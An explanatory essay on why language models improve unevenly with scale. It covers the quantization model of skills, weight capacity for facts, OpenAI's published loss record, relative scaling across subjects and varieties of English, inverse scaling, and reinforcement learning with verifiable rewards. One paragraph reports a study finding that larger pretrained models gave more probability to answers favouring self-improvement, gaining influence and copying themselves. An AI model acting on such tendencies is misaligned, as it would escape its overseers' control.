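share of skill k = k^−(α+1) / Z

where α is a positive constant and Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. On the tokens that need a skill, the loss is b before the network learns it and a afterwards. Learning a common skill lowers the average more than learning a rare one, so an ideally trained network learns them in order. After n skills,

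loss = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that need a skill beyond the nth)

To find that share, we add up k^−(α+1) for every k greater than n. The sum is close to the integral of the same function from n to infinity, which is n^−α / α. So

loss − a ≈ (b − a) / (αZ) × n^−α

and the part of the loss that training can remove follows a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss follows the same power law in model size.

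With α = 1 the numbers are easy to follow.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a skill not yet learned | Tokens that need the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.61% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.0061% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.000061% |

Each time the number of skills the network has learned grows tenfold, the amount left to learn falls to about a tenth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The line is made up of jumps, one for each skill, but by the thousandth skill they are too small to see. The average loss therefore falls smoothly even though, at every point, the network is perfect at the skills it has learned and hopeless at the rest.

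The exponent for real language models is much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for six Pythia models, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found, though a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, a model with an exponent of 0.083 must learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its removable loss.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the parity puzzle with 500 separate tasks, each about a different group of three digits out of 100. The most common task appeared thousands of times as often as the rarest. The average loss fell as a smooth power law as the networks grew or received more data. But networks learned nothing about any single task until their size or amount of data passed a certain threshold, above which they learned it. They acquired the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Results were noisier for size than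 for data, and Michaud and colleagues suspect that the random starting weights partly influenced which tasks a network learned.

### Whether language models learn in jumps

The puzzle was designed to meet the theory's assumptions, but ordinary text may not meet them. When Michaud and colleagues tracked individual tokens across the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They call the latter "polygenic", a term from genetics, meaning that several skills contribute to the prediction. They concede that learning might be gradual, with no discrete skills involved, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

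They also tried to find the skills themselves by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those with similar gradients. They assumed that similar gradients indicate that the model uses the same mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If a group's size reflects how often a skill is useful, the groups' sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. They measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but too rough to rule out many others.

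The theory's prediction for data is a sharper test. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for size. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit agrees fairly well, since a size exponent of 0.34 predicts 0.25 for data and they found 0.28. But Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for size (0.076), and Epoch AI's refit of the Hoffmann data also gives a slightly larger exponent for data. The published fits therefore don't consistently support this prediction.

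*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than one after another as in the original theory. A network that learns this way can still be uneven. In the equations of Nam and colleagues, if two skills both start at 1 percent of full strength and one appears a tenth as often as the other, the rare one is only at about 2.5 percent when the common one reaches 99 percent.

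The assumption that skills are independent is harder to defend. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) object that real passages of text rarely involve only one skill. They propose instead that a model learns concepts from texts and then builds skills from concepts. It acquires an advanced skill only after it has learned a related concept and all the simpler skills that the advanced one requires. From this they derive the same advice as Hoffmann and colleagues, to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. They also predict that performance on a task that needs skills from several levels will rise, level off and rise again.

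Experiments since 2025 favour some dependence between skills. Networks learned the composite parity task only alongside its components, so frequency alone does not determine what a network learns, though the results of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues on rare tasks show that it still matters a great deal. A realistic version of the theory would need to include both effects, and it would still predict an uneven model. Dependence might add to the unevenness, since a model that lacks one simple skill would also lack everything built on it.

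### How much the weights can hold

The quantization model assumes that each skill uses some of a network's capacity. Researchers have measured the capacity for facts in bits. A bit is the information in one fair coin toss, and a random choice from 1,000 names contains about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000).

In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the training text contained. When the models saw each fact about 1,000 times, they stored about 2 bits per weight. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues (not the group that proposed the jaggedness index) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They estimated that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. They also found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages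 until their capacity was full, then memorised less of each one as the amount of text grew. The two groups used different data and counting methods, and both used models far smaller than today's largest.

At 2 bits per weight, one of the invented capitals takes up about five weights, so a model with a billion weights could hold 200 million of them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Leading models are much larger, so a shortage of space cannot be the main reason they fail to give the opening hours of a village library.

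Repetition is a more likely reason. When Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw each fact only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per weight instead of 2. When worthless text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the models stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge, even though they still saw each useful fact 100 times. Labeling the useful documents recovered much of the loss. Capacity in bits is therefore an upper limit, and a model may store far less than that about a given subject.

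The weighted sum explains why rare facts do so badly in this competition. Suppose one capital appears ten times in 10 trillion training tokens. Learning it perfectly saves a loss of 6.9 each time, which lowers the average by

10 × 6.9 / 10,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000000007

If a model gets slightly better at using commas, and its loss falls by 0.01 on 1 percent of tokens, the average loss falls by 0.0001. That is more than ten million times the reduction from learning the fact, so training that minimises the average favours improving comma use far more strongly. The fact also appears only ten times during training, with trillions of other tokens in between.

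Larger models cope better with rare material. They have more room for obscure facts, and Huang and colleagues traced part of this advantage to less forgetting between examples. Even so, some facts will always be too rare for a given model to learn from its training set.

A model's knowledge of a subject depends heavily on how often the training text repeats it. If models learn common facts first and add rarer ones as they grow, we would expect the average loss to fall smoothly, even though models of every size leave some facts unlearned.

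### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the average losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, measured before post-training. Cotra and colleagues analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

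overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gave to the right token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent. These changes look modest beside the difference between a chatbot that struggled with school problems and a model that proves famous conjectures.

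The record plots loss against calendar date rather than size, data or computation, so it is not a scaling law. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training computation. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects the company catching up, and the pace may not last. gw is not certain of this, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

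Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. One concern is that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This matters because the loss is an average per token. If a file has a total penalty of 900 and is split into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.9. A tokenizer that split it into 900 longer tokens would give an average of 1.0, even if the model predicted the file equally well. An uncorrected change like this could hide real progress. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

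If we accept the figures, they are strong evidence that OpenAI's base models have become better at predicting OpenAI's code, and that they have recently improved much faster. Some of that improvement probably extends to other work. Code contains logic, arithmetic and comments in English, and a network that learns to follow a long program may also get better at following a long argument. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself, in his post, lists the gap between loss and practical evaluations as a weakness of the measure.

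A loss measured only on code gives every other kind of text a weight of zero in the weighted sum. A developer could lower it by putting more code into the training mixture, and the model's knowledge of medicine or Portuguese might stay the same or get worse. Raschka mentions working out how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares training collections from 2019 to 2025. Because the models had learned from different text, Patel and Han could not fairly compare them by their loss on one fixed dataset, so they used scores on ten benchmarks instead. They found that better data was worth a twelvefold increase in computation, and better model designs a 3.7-fold increase. OpenAI has surely changed its training data many times since GPT-3.5, so comparing its models by their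 loss on one fixed dataset calls for the same caution.

### When loss and capability disagree

Models can improve substantially from one generation to the next with little change in loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. He attributes most of the progress in that period to post-training and to models that reason before they answer.

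Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which models learn from rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal losses but score 127 and 149 on a general capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives the figures for two more OpenAI models.

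| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so ranking models by loss can put them in the wrong order. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140. These models are old, but the reason for the mismatch still applies to new ones, since every leading developer uses reinforcement learning. The index is also an average, so it cannot show which abilities improved.

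Since February the disagreement has reversed. Improvement in OpenAI's loss on one company's code has accelerated sevenfold, a sharp break from its earlier trend, but two broad measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note of 5 December, METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons at length before answering can improve its test score, whereas loss measures each prediction without such reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

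Larsen and colleagues show with an extreme example that a very capable model could have a terrible loss. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be brilliant at almost everything. But it gives a probability of zero to any token that contains the letter, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single such token in the test text makes its average loss infinite. If such tokens made up 1 percent of the text and the model instead gave each a probability of one in a billion, they would add about 0.2 to the average. A model that would otherwise score 0.76 would then score worse than GPT-4.

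OpenAI could make its record more informative by publishing separate losses for medical papers, contracts, mathematics and other languages. The acceleration would look general if all of these losses started falling faster in February 2026, but it would look like progress at predicting code if only the loss on code did.

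## How different tasks respond to scale

OpenAI reported one loss for one kind of text. Researchers who measure many kinds of text and tasks separately, usually in much smaller models, find that the same increase in scale improves performance on some far more than on others.

### The ratio of two errors

Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, to find out whether scale narrows or widens the gaps in performance between different kinds of text (*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2025). CommonPile contains only openly licensed material, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC combines web text with machine-written paraphrases. Each training run used between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations, and the researchers compared the best model sizes at each compute budget.

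They assume that the error on each kind of text follows its own power law in the number of operations, F:

E(F) = α × F^(−β)

Here α sets the level of the error and β sets how fast it falls. Dividing the error on one kind of text by the error on a baseline gives another power law:

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

The constant γ is the ratio of the two α values, and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the other text's β. The relative gap grows if Δβ is positive, because the baseline improves faster, and shrinks if Δβ is negative.

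Suppose the baseline has an exponent of 0.10 and the other text has an exponent of 0.05. A tenfold increase in computation multiplies the baseline error by 0.79 and the other error by 0.89. Both errors fall, but the ratio of the other error to the baseline error grows by a factor of 10^0.05, or about 1.12, with each tenfold increase.

The ratio between two errors can grow while the difference between them shrinks. If both errors in this example start at 1, they are 0.25 and 0.50 after a millionfold increase, and 0.06 and 0.25 after another millionfold increase. The ratio has doubled from 2 to 4, while the difference has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.19. Whether the model's performance has become more even depends on whether small errors still matter to the user.

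### Academic subjects, varieties of English and risky answers

Held and colleagues first compared groups of subjects in MMLU, using science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. The table shows how far the other groups trailed at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Training data | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → 5% or less | 16% → 5% or less | 19% → 5% or less |
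| DCLM | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

This supports the idea that scale evens out a model's knowledge. The gaps shrank with all three collections, although the humanities, which include law and philosophy, were still well behind in the models trained on DCLM.

However, the formula doesn't predict that losses on the subjects will stay level. With Nemotron-CC, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on the humanities, which implies exponents of roughly 0.10 and 0.15. If both trends continued, the losses would be equal at about 2 × 10^20 operations, and beyond that the humanities loss would be lower. The ratio between them would keep changing with scale rather than settle at 1. The losses may well stay close in larger models, but only if the trends change.

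Held and colleagues found a different result for varieties of English. They used written texts from the International Corpus of English, which samples each country in the same way, with American English as the baseline. The models improved on every variety. With each tenfold increase in computation, the gap to American English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canada, hardly changed for Singapore, and grew by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Sri Lanka and by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigeria.

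Models tended to improve faster with scale on varieties that had more English speakers online when the corpus was compiled. Across the ten varieties, the correlation between a country's online population and the rate of improvement was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training data. This is probably because people in those countries wrote more of the text on the web, though a sample of ten countries is too small to rule out other explanations. The ranking of varieties also changed with scale. In the models trained on DCLM, Canadian and Sri Lankan English swapped places at about 3 × 10^19 operations, so a test at a single scale can't show which users will be worst served at larger ones.

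These shifts seem to come from larger models rather than longer training. The gaps changed much as before when the researchers enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, but all the varieties improved in parallel when they trained a single small model on more text.

These gaps are in how well a model predicts text from a country, which is only a rough guide to how well it serves people there. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that communities may disagree about what makes an output good, so a model can improve steadily on one metric without getting better by some communities' standards.

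For the last comparison, Held and colleagues used questions about behaviour that could make an AI system dangerous, and measured the probability that each model gave to the risky answer. With more computation, models became more likely to choose answers that favoured improving themselves, gaining influence or copying themselves. Answers that favoured deceiving users or resisting shutdown stayed about as likely or became less so. Scale can therefore push answers on related topics in different directions. But these models had only been pretrained, and agreeing with a statement is not the same as acting on it, so the result is little guide to how a finished AI agent would behave.

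### The best model size for facts and for code

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training takes roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

so 6 × 10^18 operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. A model that is too small can't hold enough, and one that is too large sees too little text. Somewhere in between is the size with the lowest loss.

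Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best model size for a given compute budget is the same for different skills. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets and measured their loss on 19 datasets of factual questions or programming tasks. They compared the best size for each skill with the best size for general text, calculated from a formula published by Llama 3's developers. The best size was larger than the general-text size for factual questions and smaller for code, where the remaining compute was used to train on more text.

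The mix of training data seems to explain only part of this. About 58 percent of the data was rich in facts and only 20 percent was code, so at the smallest budget the researchers varied the share of factual text from 22 to 85 percent and the share of code from 11 to more than 80 percent. Increasing a skill's share of the data raised the best model size for that skill. But when factual text and code made up equal shares, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, which fits the idea that each arbitrary fact takes up its own share of a network's capacity.

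With an ordinary mix of data, no single model size is best for both skills. The best sizes were the same when the training data contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text, but moving towards that mix raised the loss on general web text. The recommended size also depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on code. The two measures gave sizes that differed by more than 30 percent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 percent at the three largest.

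*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) also reports that code needs more text per parameter than ordinary language does. It finds that this difference grows with compute, whereas Roberts and colleagues found that the preference for larger models on factual questions was strongest at low compute budgets. A compromise may do little harm in practice anyway, because the loss changes less with model size at large budgets. Roberts and colleagues had enough compute to vary the data only at their smallest budget, so nobody knows whether the correction works the same way in a commercial model.

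### Tasks without a clean trend

So far the measure has been loss on a given kind of text. Users care more about whether answers are right, and accuracy is often harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, did. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

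- **Inverse:** scores fall as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction, for instance by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** scores improve overall but vary so much that the trend is hard to use.
- **Trendless:** scores have no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stay low, rise steeply and then level off.

Models also improved on noisy and breakthrough tasks, which fall outside the 39 percent, but when and by how much would have been hard to predict from small models' results.

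The classification also depends on the experiment, so some of the irregularity comes from the measurements. Lourie and colleagues compared results from two groups of researchers who had used some of the same tasks and training datasets. Commonsense QA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, had a clean trend in one group's results and a nonmonotonic one in the other's. The groups had used different prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one study only because that study's models were too similar in loss.

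*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the previous study, found improvement, plateaus and decline among 66 tasks. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's accuracy would change after the first fifth of its training. The network's typical error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss.

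They also tried versions of the predictor with less information. On eight of the ten benchmarks they list, a version given the average loss did worse than one given only earlier accuracy. A version given the model's probability for each individual token did best on all ten. The individual probabilities evidently contain information about particular tasks that is lost in the average.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

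An earlier dispute was about breakthrough tasks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear only once models pass a certain size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples. Others worried that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

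Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps could come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
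| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each digit improves steadily with scale seems to learn addition suddenly when only fully correct answers count. Giving credit for each correct digit would show the gradual progress.

According to Barez and colleagues, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal activity. In the earlier experiments on the parity puzzle, too, networks learned nothing about a task until they reached a threshold. Even where scoring does explain a jump, the strict score may be the one that matters, as when an accountant needs every digit of a total to be correct.

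Arithmetic is the most famous example, but the leading models' results in the elementary tests of November 2026 suggest that it is no longer a weakness. The original graphs showed how well models performed in 2022, and a low score at the largest size then available was a poor predictor of how later models would perform.

### Inverse scaling

If larger models did worse on some tasks, that would be even stronger evidence against uniform improvement. Researchers in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition whose results appeared in 2023, looked for such tasks and found several causes of the decline. One is a strong habit learned from the training text. For instance, a model told to repeat a proverb with a changed ending may write the familiar ending instead. A larger model may know the proverb better and so make this mistake more often.

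Many of these declines reversed when Wei and colleagues tested larger models, and worked examples or written reasoning removed some of the failures. In hindsight neglect, one of the best-known tasks, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but the company reported in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

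Among newer models, larger ones still do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models that handle pictures and text, from four families. They compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family on narrow categories of question, and counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model beat the larger one by at least five questions. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent.

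Many of these cases could be due to chance. In 133 of them, the smaller model's lead was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If every pair of models had been equally good, chance could have produced up to about 520 such results among the 10,434 comparisons. The total is therefore weak evidence that inverse scaling is common.

The largest cases are more convincing. On jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got 84 percent right, while one with 30 billion got 60 percent. The 30-billion model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it is not larger in every sense. But an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also scored 22 points below the 4-billion one, and in the Molmo family, the 4-billion model beat the 8-billion one by about 21 points. Thirteen categories showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four families,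 which would be surprising if the cause were chance or one developer's mistake.

Most of the curves went up and down with size instead of falling steadily. Models in a family can also differ in training data and in the part that processes images, so size may not be the cause. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have hurt some models' performance more than others'. Larger models usually did better overall, but a buyer who needs jigsaw-like visual skills should still test the smaller one.

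Text-only models have similar exceptions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1 percent and large ones 41.5 percent. These problems made up 4 to 11 percent of each benchmark. The paper selected them because they showed this pattern, which explains part of the gap.

### How the question is asked

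Held and colleagues think much of the disagreement about predictability comes from how researchers ask questions and score answers. They compared three formats on MMLU, a benchmark that some researchers had described as a case of unpredictable emergence. Each format can be used to test, for example, whether a model knows which gas is most abundant in the Earth's atmosphere.

In the standard format, the prompt lists the options as A to D and researchers compare the model's probabilities for the four letters. A small model may associate the atmosphere with nitrogen but not have learned to answer with a letter, so its score reflects its grasp of the format as well as its knowledge. In the continuation format, the prompt leaves out the options and researchers compare the model's probabilities for the answers themselves. The model no longer has to answer with a letter, but it may divide its probability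 between "carbon dioxide" and "CO2" when only one of them is an answer option.

The third format shows the options and then compares the probabilities of complete answers such as "A. Nitrogen". The table shows the share of the variation in loss between models that scale could explain, and the highest accuracy any model reached.

| Format | Variation explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
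| Letter only | 28% | 82.0% |
| Continuation | 68% | 57.7% |
| Letter and full answer | 61% | 81.3% |

With the same questions and model weights, changing what counted as the answer more than doubled the share of variation that scale explained, and the third format barely reduced accuracy. This is strong evidence that some of the irregular trends in the literature come from poor measurement. It also fits the earlier finding that a model can answer correctly about a fact in one format but not in another. Even in the most predictable format, scale left about a third of the variation unexplained.

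Poorly chosen training settings can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. With only 4 combinations per model size, they could see no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, as the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent for those with 134 million. These results are for pretraining loss, and the researchers accept that better metrics reduce irregularity on tasks without eliminating it.

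### Smooth curves with different slopes

The most thorough reply to Lourie, Hu and Cho comes from researchers at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that accuracy, Q, follows a simple formula in the amount of computation, C:

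−ln Q = A / C^α

On multiple-choice tests, Q was first adjusted for guessing. If the right-hand side of the formula starts at 6 and halves with each step, accuracy rises from 0.2 percent to 5, 22, 47 and 69 percent, so a regular formula can produce a curve that looks like a sudden improvement.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6. The method works only if the mix of training data stays the same. The model must also already be clearly better than chance at the task, so the formula can't predict when an ability will first appear.

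Improvement can be predictable but unequal, because each benchmark has its own A and α. The same increase in computation may add many points to one score and few to another. The researchers also trained a series of models on C4, a collection of general web text, without the code and mathematics in their main training mix. As computation increased, accuracy rose smoothly on eight of the benchmarks but stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

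Better measurement therefore weakens the claim that scaling is erratic, but it doesn't show that scaling is uniform. Held and colleagues, who argue for better prompts, measured consistently and still found that subjects converged while some varieties of English fell further behind. Multiple-choice scoring can't explain the differences between varieties, because that test used only the loss on ordinary text. The irregularities in Lourie and colleagues' 28 tasks are less certain, since some might become smooth curves with a different format or a wider range of models.

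How far these trends extend is uncertain. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives 10^25 operations as the budget of a modern pretraining run, which is 100,000 times the largest budget in Held and colleagues' study and more than 3,000 times the largest in Roberts and colleagues' study. If the gap between Nigerian and American English kept growing at the measured rate through five more tenfold increases in budget, it would widen by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points. That may or may not matter to users, because nobody has established how differences in loss between varieties of English affect the usefulness of answers.

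Evidence from released models covers larger training runs but is less controlled. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 versions of openly available models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated a near-ceiling, the score that only about 2 percent of models exceed. They then tested whether estimates fitted to older models still held for newer ones.

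On four benchmarks, covering knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning, the ceiling on scores for a given amount of pretraining computation hardly changed between model generations. On difficult competition mathematics, it kept rising. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the ceiling on the knowledge test but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. For those two skills, much of the difference between models came from what developers did after pretraining.

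## How developers' choice of data and rewards shapes the profile

Scaling laws for pretraining don't cover a later stage of training, in which developers choose which tasks the model practises and which attempts to reward. These choices now have a large effect on which abilities become strong.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of predicting existing text. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can score an attempt by checking its answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a review of the year quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy describes RLVR as the major new stage that developers added to training in 2025.

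*The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into tasks, a harness (the tools the model may use), rollouts (recorded attempts), a reward and a trainer. A task might be to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 6 or 9, where the correct answer is 22.

1. The model writes eight solutions. It chooses its words partly at random, so they differ. Some count the multiples of 18 twice and arrive at 27.
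2. A program compares each final answer with 22 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The trainer calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of the group.
4. It then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

As of June 2026, most trainers used an algorithm called GRPO, which in its usual form makes the comparison like this:

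advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to avoid counting numbers twice. According to Karpathy, models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate steps and go back and forth between approaches without anyone teaching them to.

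If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt will get at least one of eight right only about 8 percent of the time. RLVR therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally, which depends on its pretraining. It can also make a model more uneven, since tasks the model sometimes gets right can improve quickly while those it never gets right earn no reward.

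Karpathy lists three conditions for this kind of practice in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Developers must be able to start a new attempt, run many attempts efficiently, and reward them. Mathematics and programming meet all three, because a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run a program's tests thousands of times an hour. A company's marketing strategy fails all three because it takes months to show results, the company can't try again with the same customers, and sales may rise for other reasons.

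Even in mathematics, the reward is imperfect. A solution that reaches the correct answer of 22 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

### "Verifiable" plus "labs care"

Karpathy uses this to explain why models are so uneven. In an April 2026 talk, recorded in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he said that models are strongest in subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and code, and remain rough elsewhere. His example was Claude Opus 4.7, which could reorganise a program of 100,000 lines. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, leading models of the time recommended walking, even though the car has to be there too.

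Checkable rewards are only half of his explanation, which he summed up as "some kind of combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". Developers could build practice tasks for many checkable skills but mostly do so for those with commercial value. In another April post, quoted by Willison (2026), he says coding has progressed because tests provide a clear reward and because business customers pay well for the results, so the largest share of a developer's staff works on it. The pattern Epoch AI called "Claudiness" may be an example, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents.

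Developers' choice of pretraining text also matters. Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing", and gave chess as an example. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and he attributed most of the improvement to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add, though he was recalling something he had read online. Many people had taken the improvement for general progress.

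### Checking the chess example

OpenAI disclosed in a December 2023 paper, quoted by Willison (2024), that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players with an Elo rating of at least 1,800. (Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many points.) Willison thought OpenAI's use of these games explained why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024.

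A network can also learn to play chess from game records alone. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a network with 50 million weights that was trained to predict the next character in the records of 5 million games. After one day of training on four graphics cards, it played at about 1,300 Elo. GPT-3 had 3,500 times as many weights, so a model's size is a poor guide to how well it plays chess unless we also know what it was trained on.

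The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is less clear. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that one version of GPT-3.5, which continued text instead of chatting, played at about 1,750 Elo, although it made illegal moves in about 16 percent of its games. The chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more error-prone. The older generation therefore included a model that played fairly well, and training a model to chat may have weakened its chess. OpenAI's disclosure covers only GPT-4, so it doesn't show which games GPT-3.5 was trained on. The evidence supports Karpathy's general point about data better than it supports his account of this jump.

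Chess also shows that language models don't automatically become good at a task just because the answers are easy to check. A chess engine can judge any move almost instantly, yet leading reasoning models made illegal moves and simple blunders in an exhibition in August 2025. When researchers trained language models on chess with rewards from an engine, the models levelled off far below expert strength, apparently because they had learned too little about the game in pretraining.

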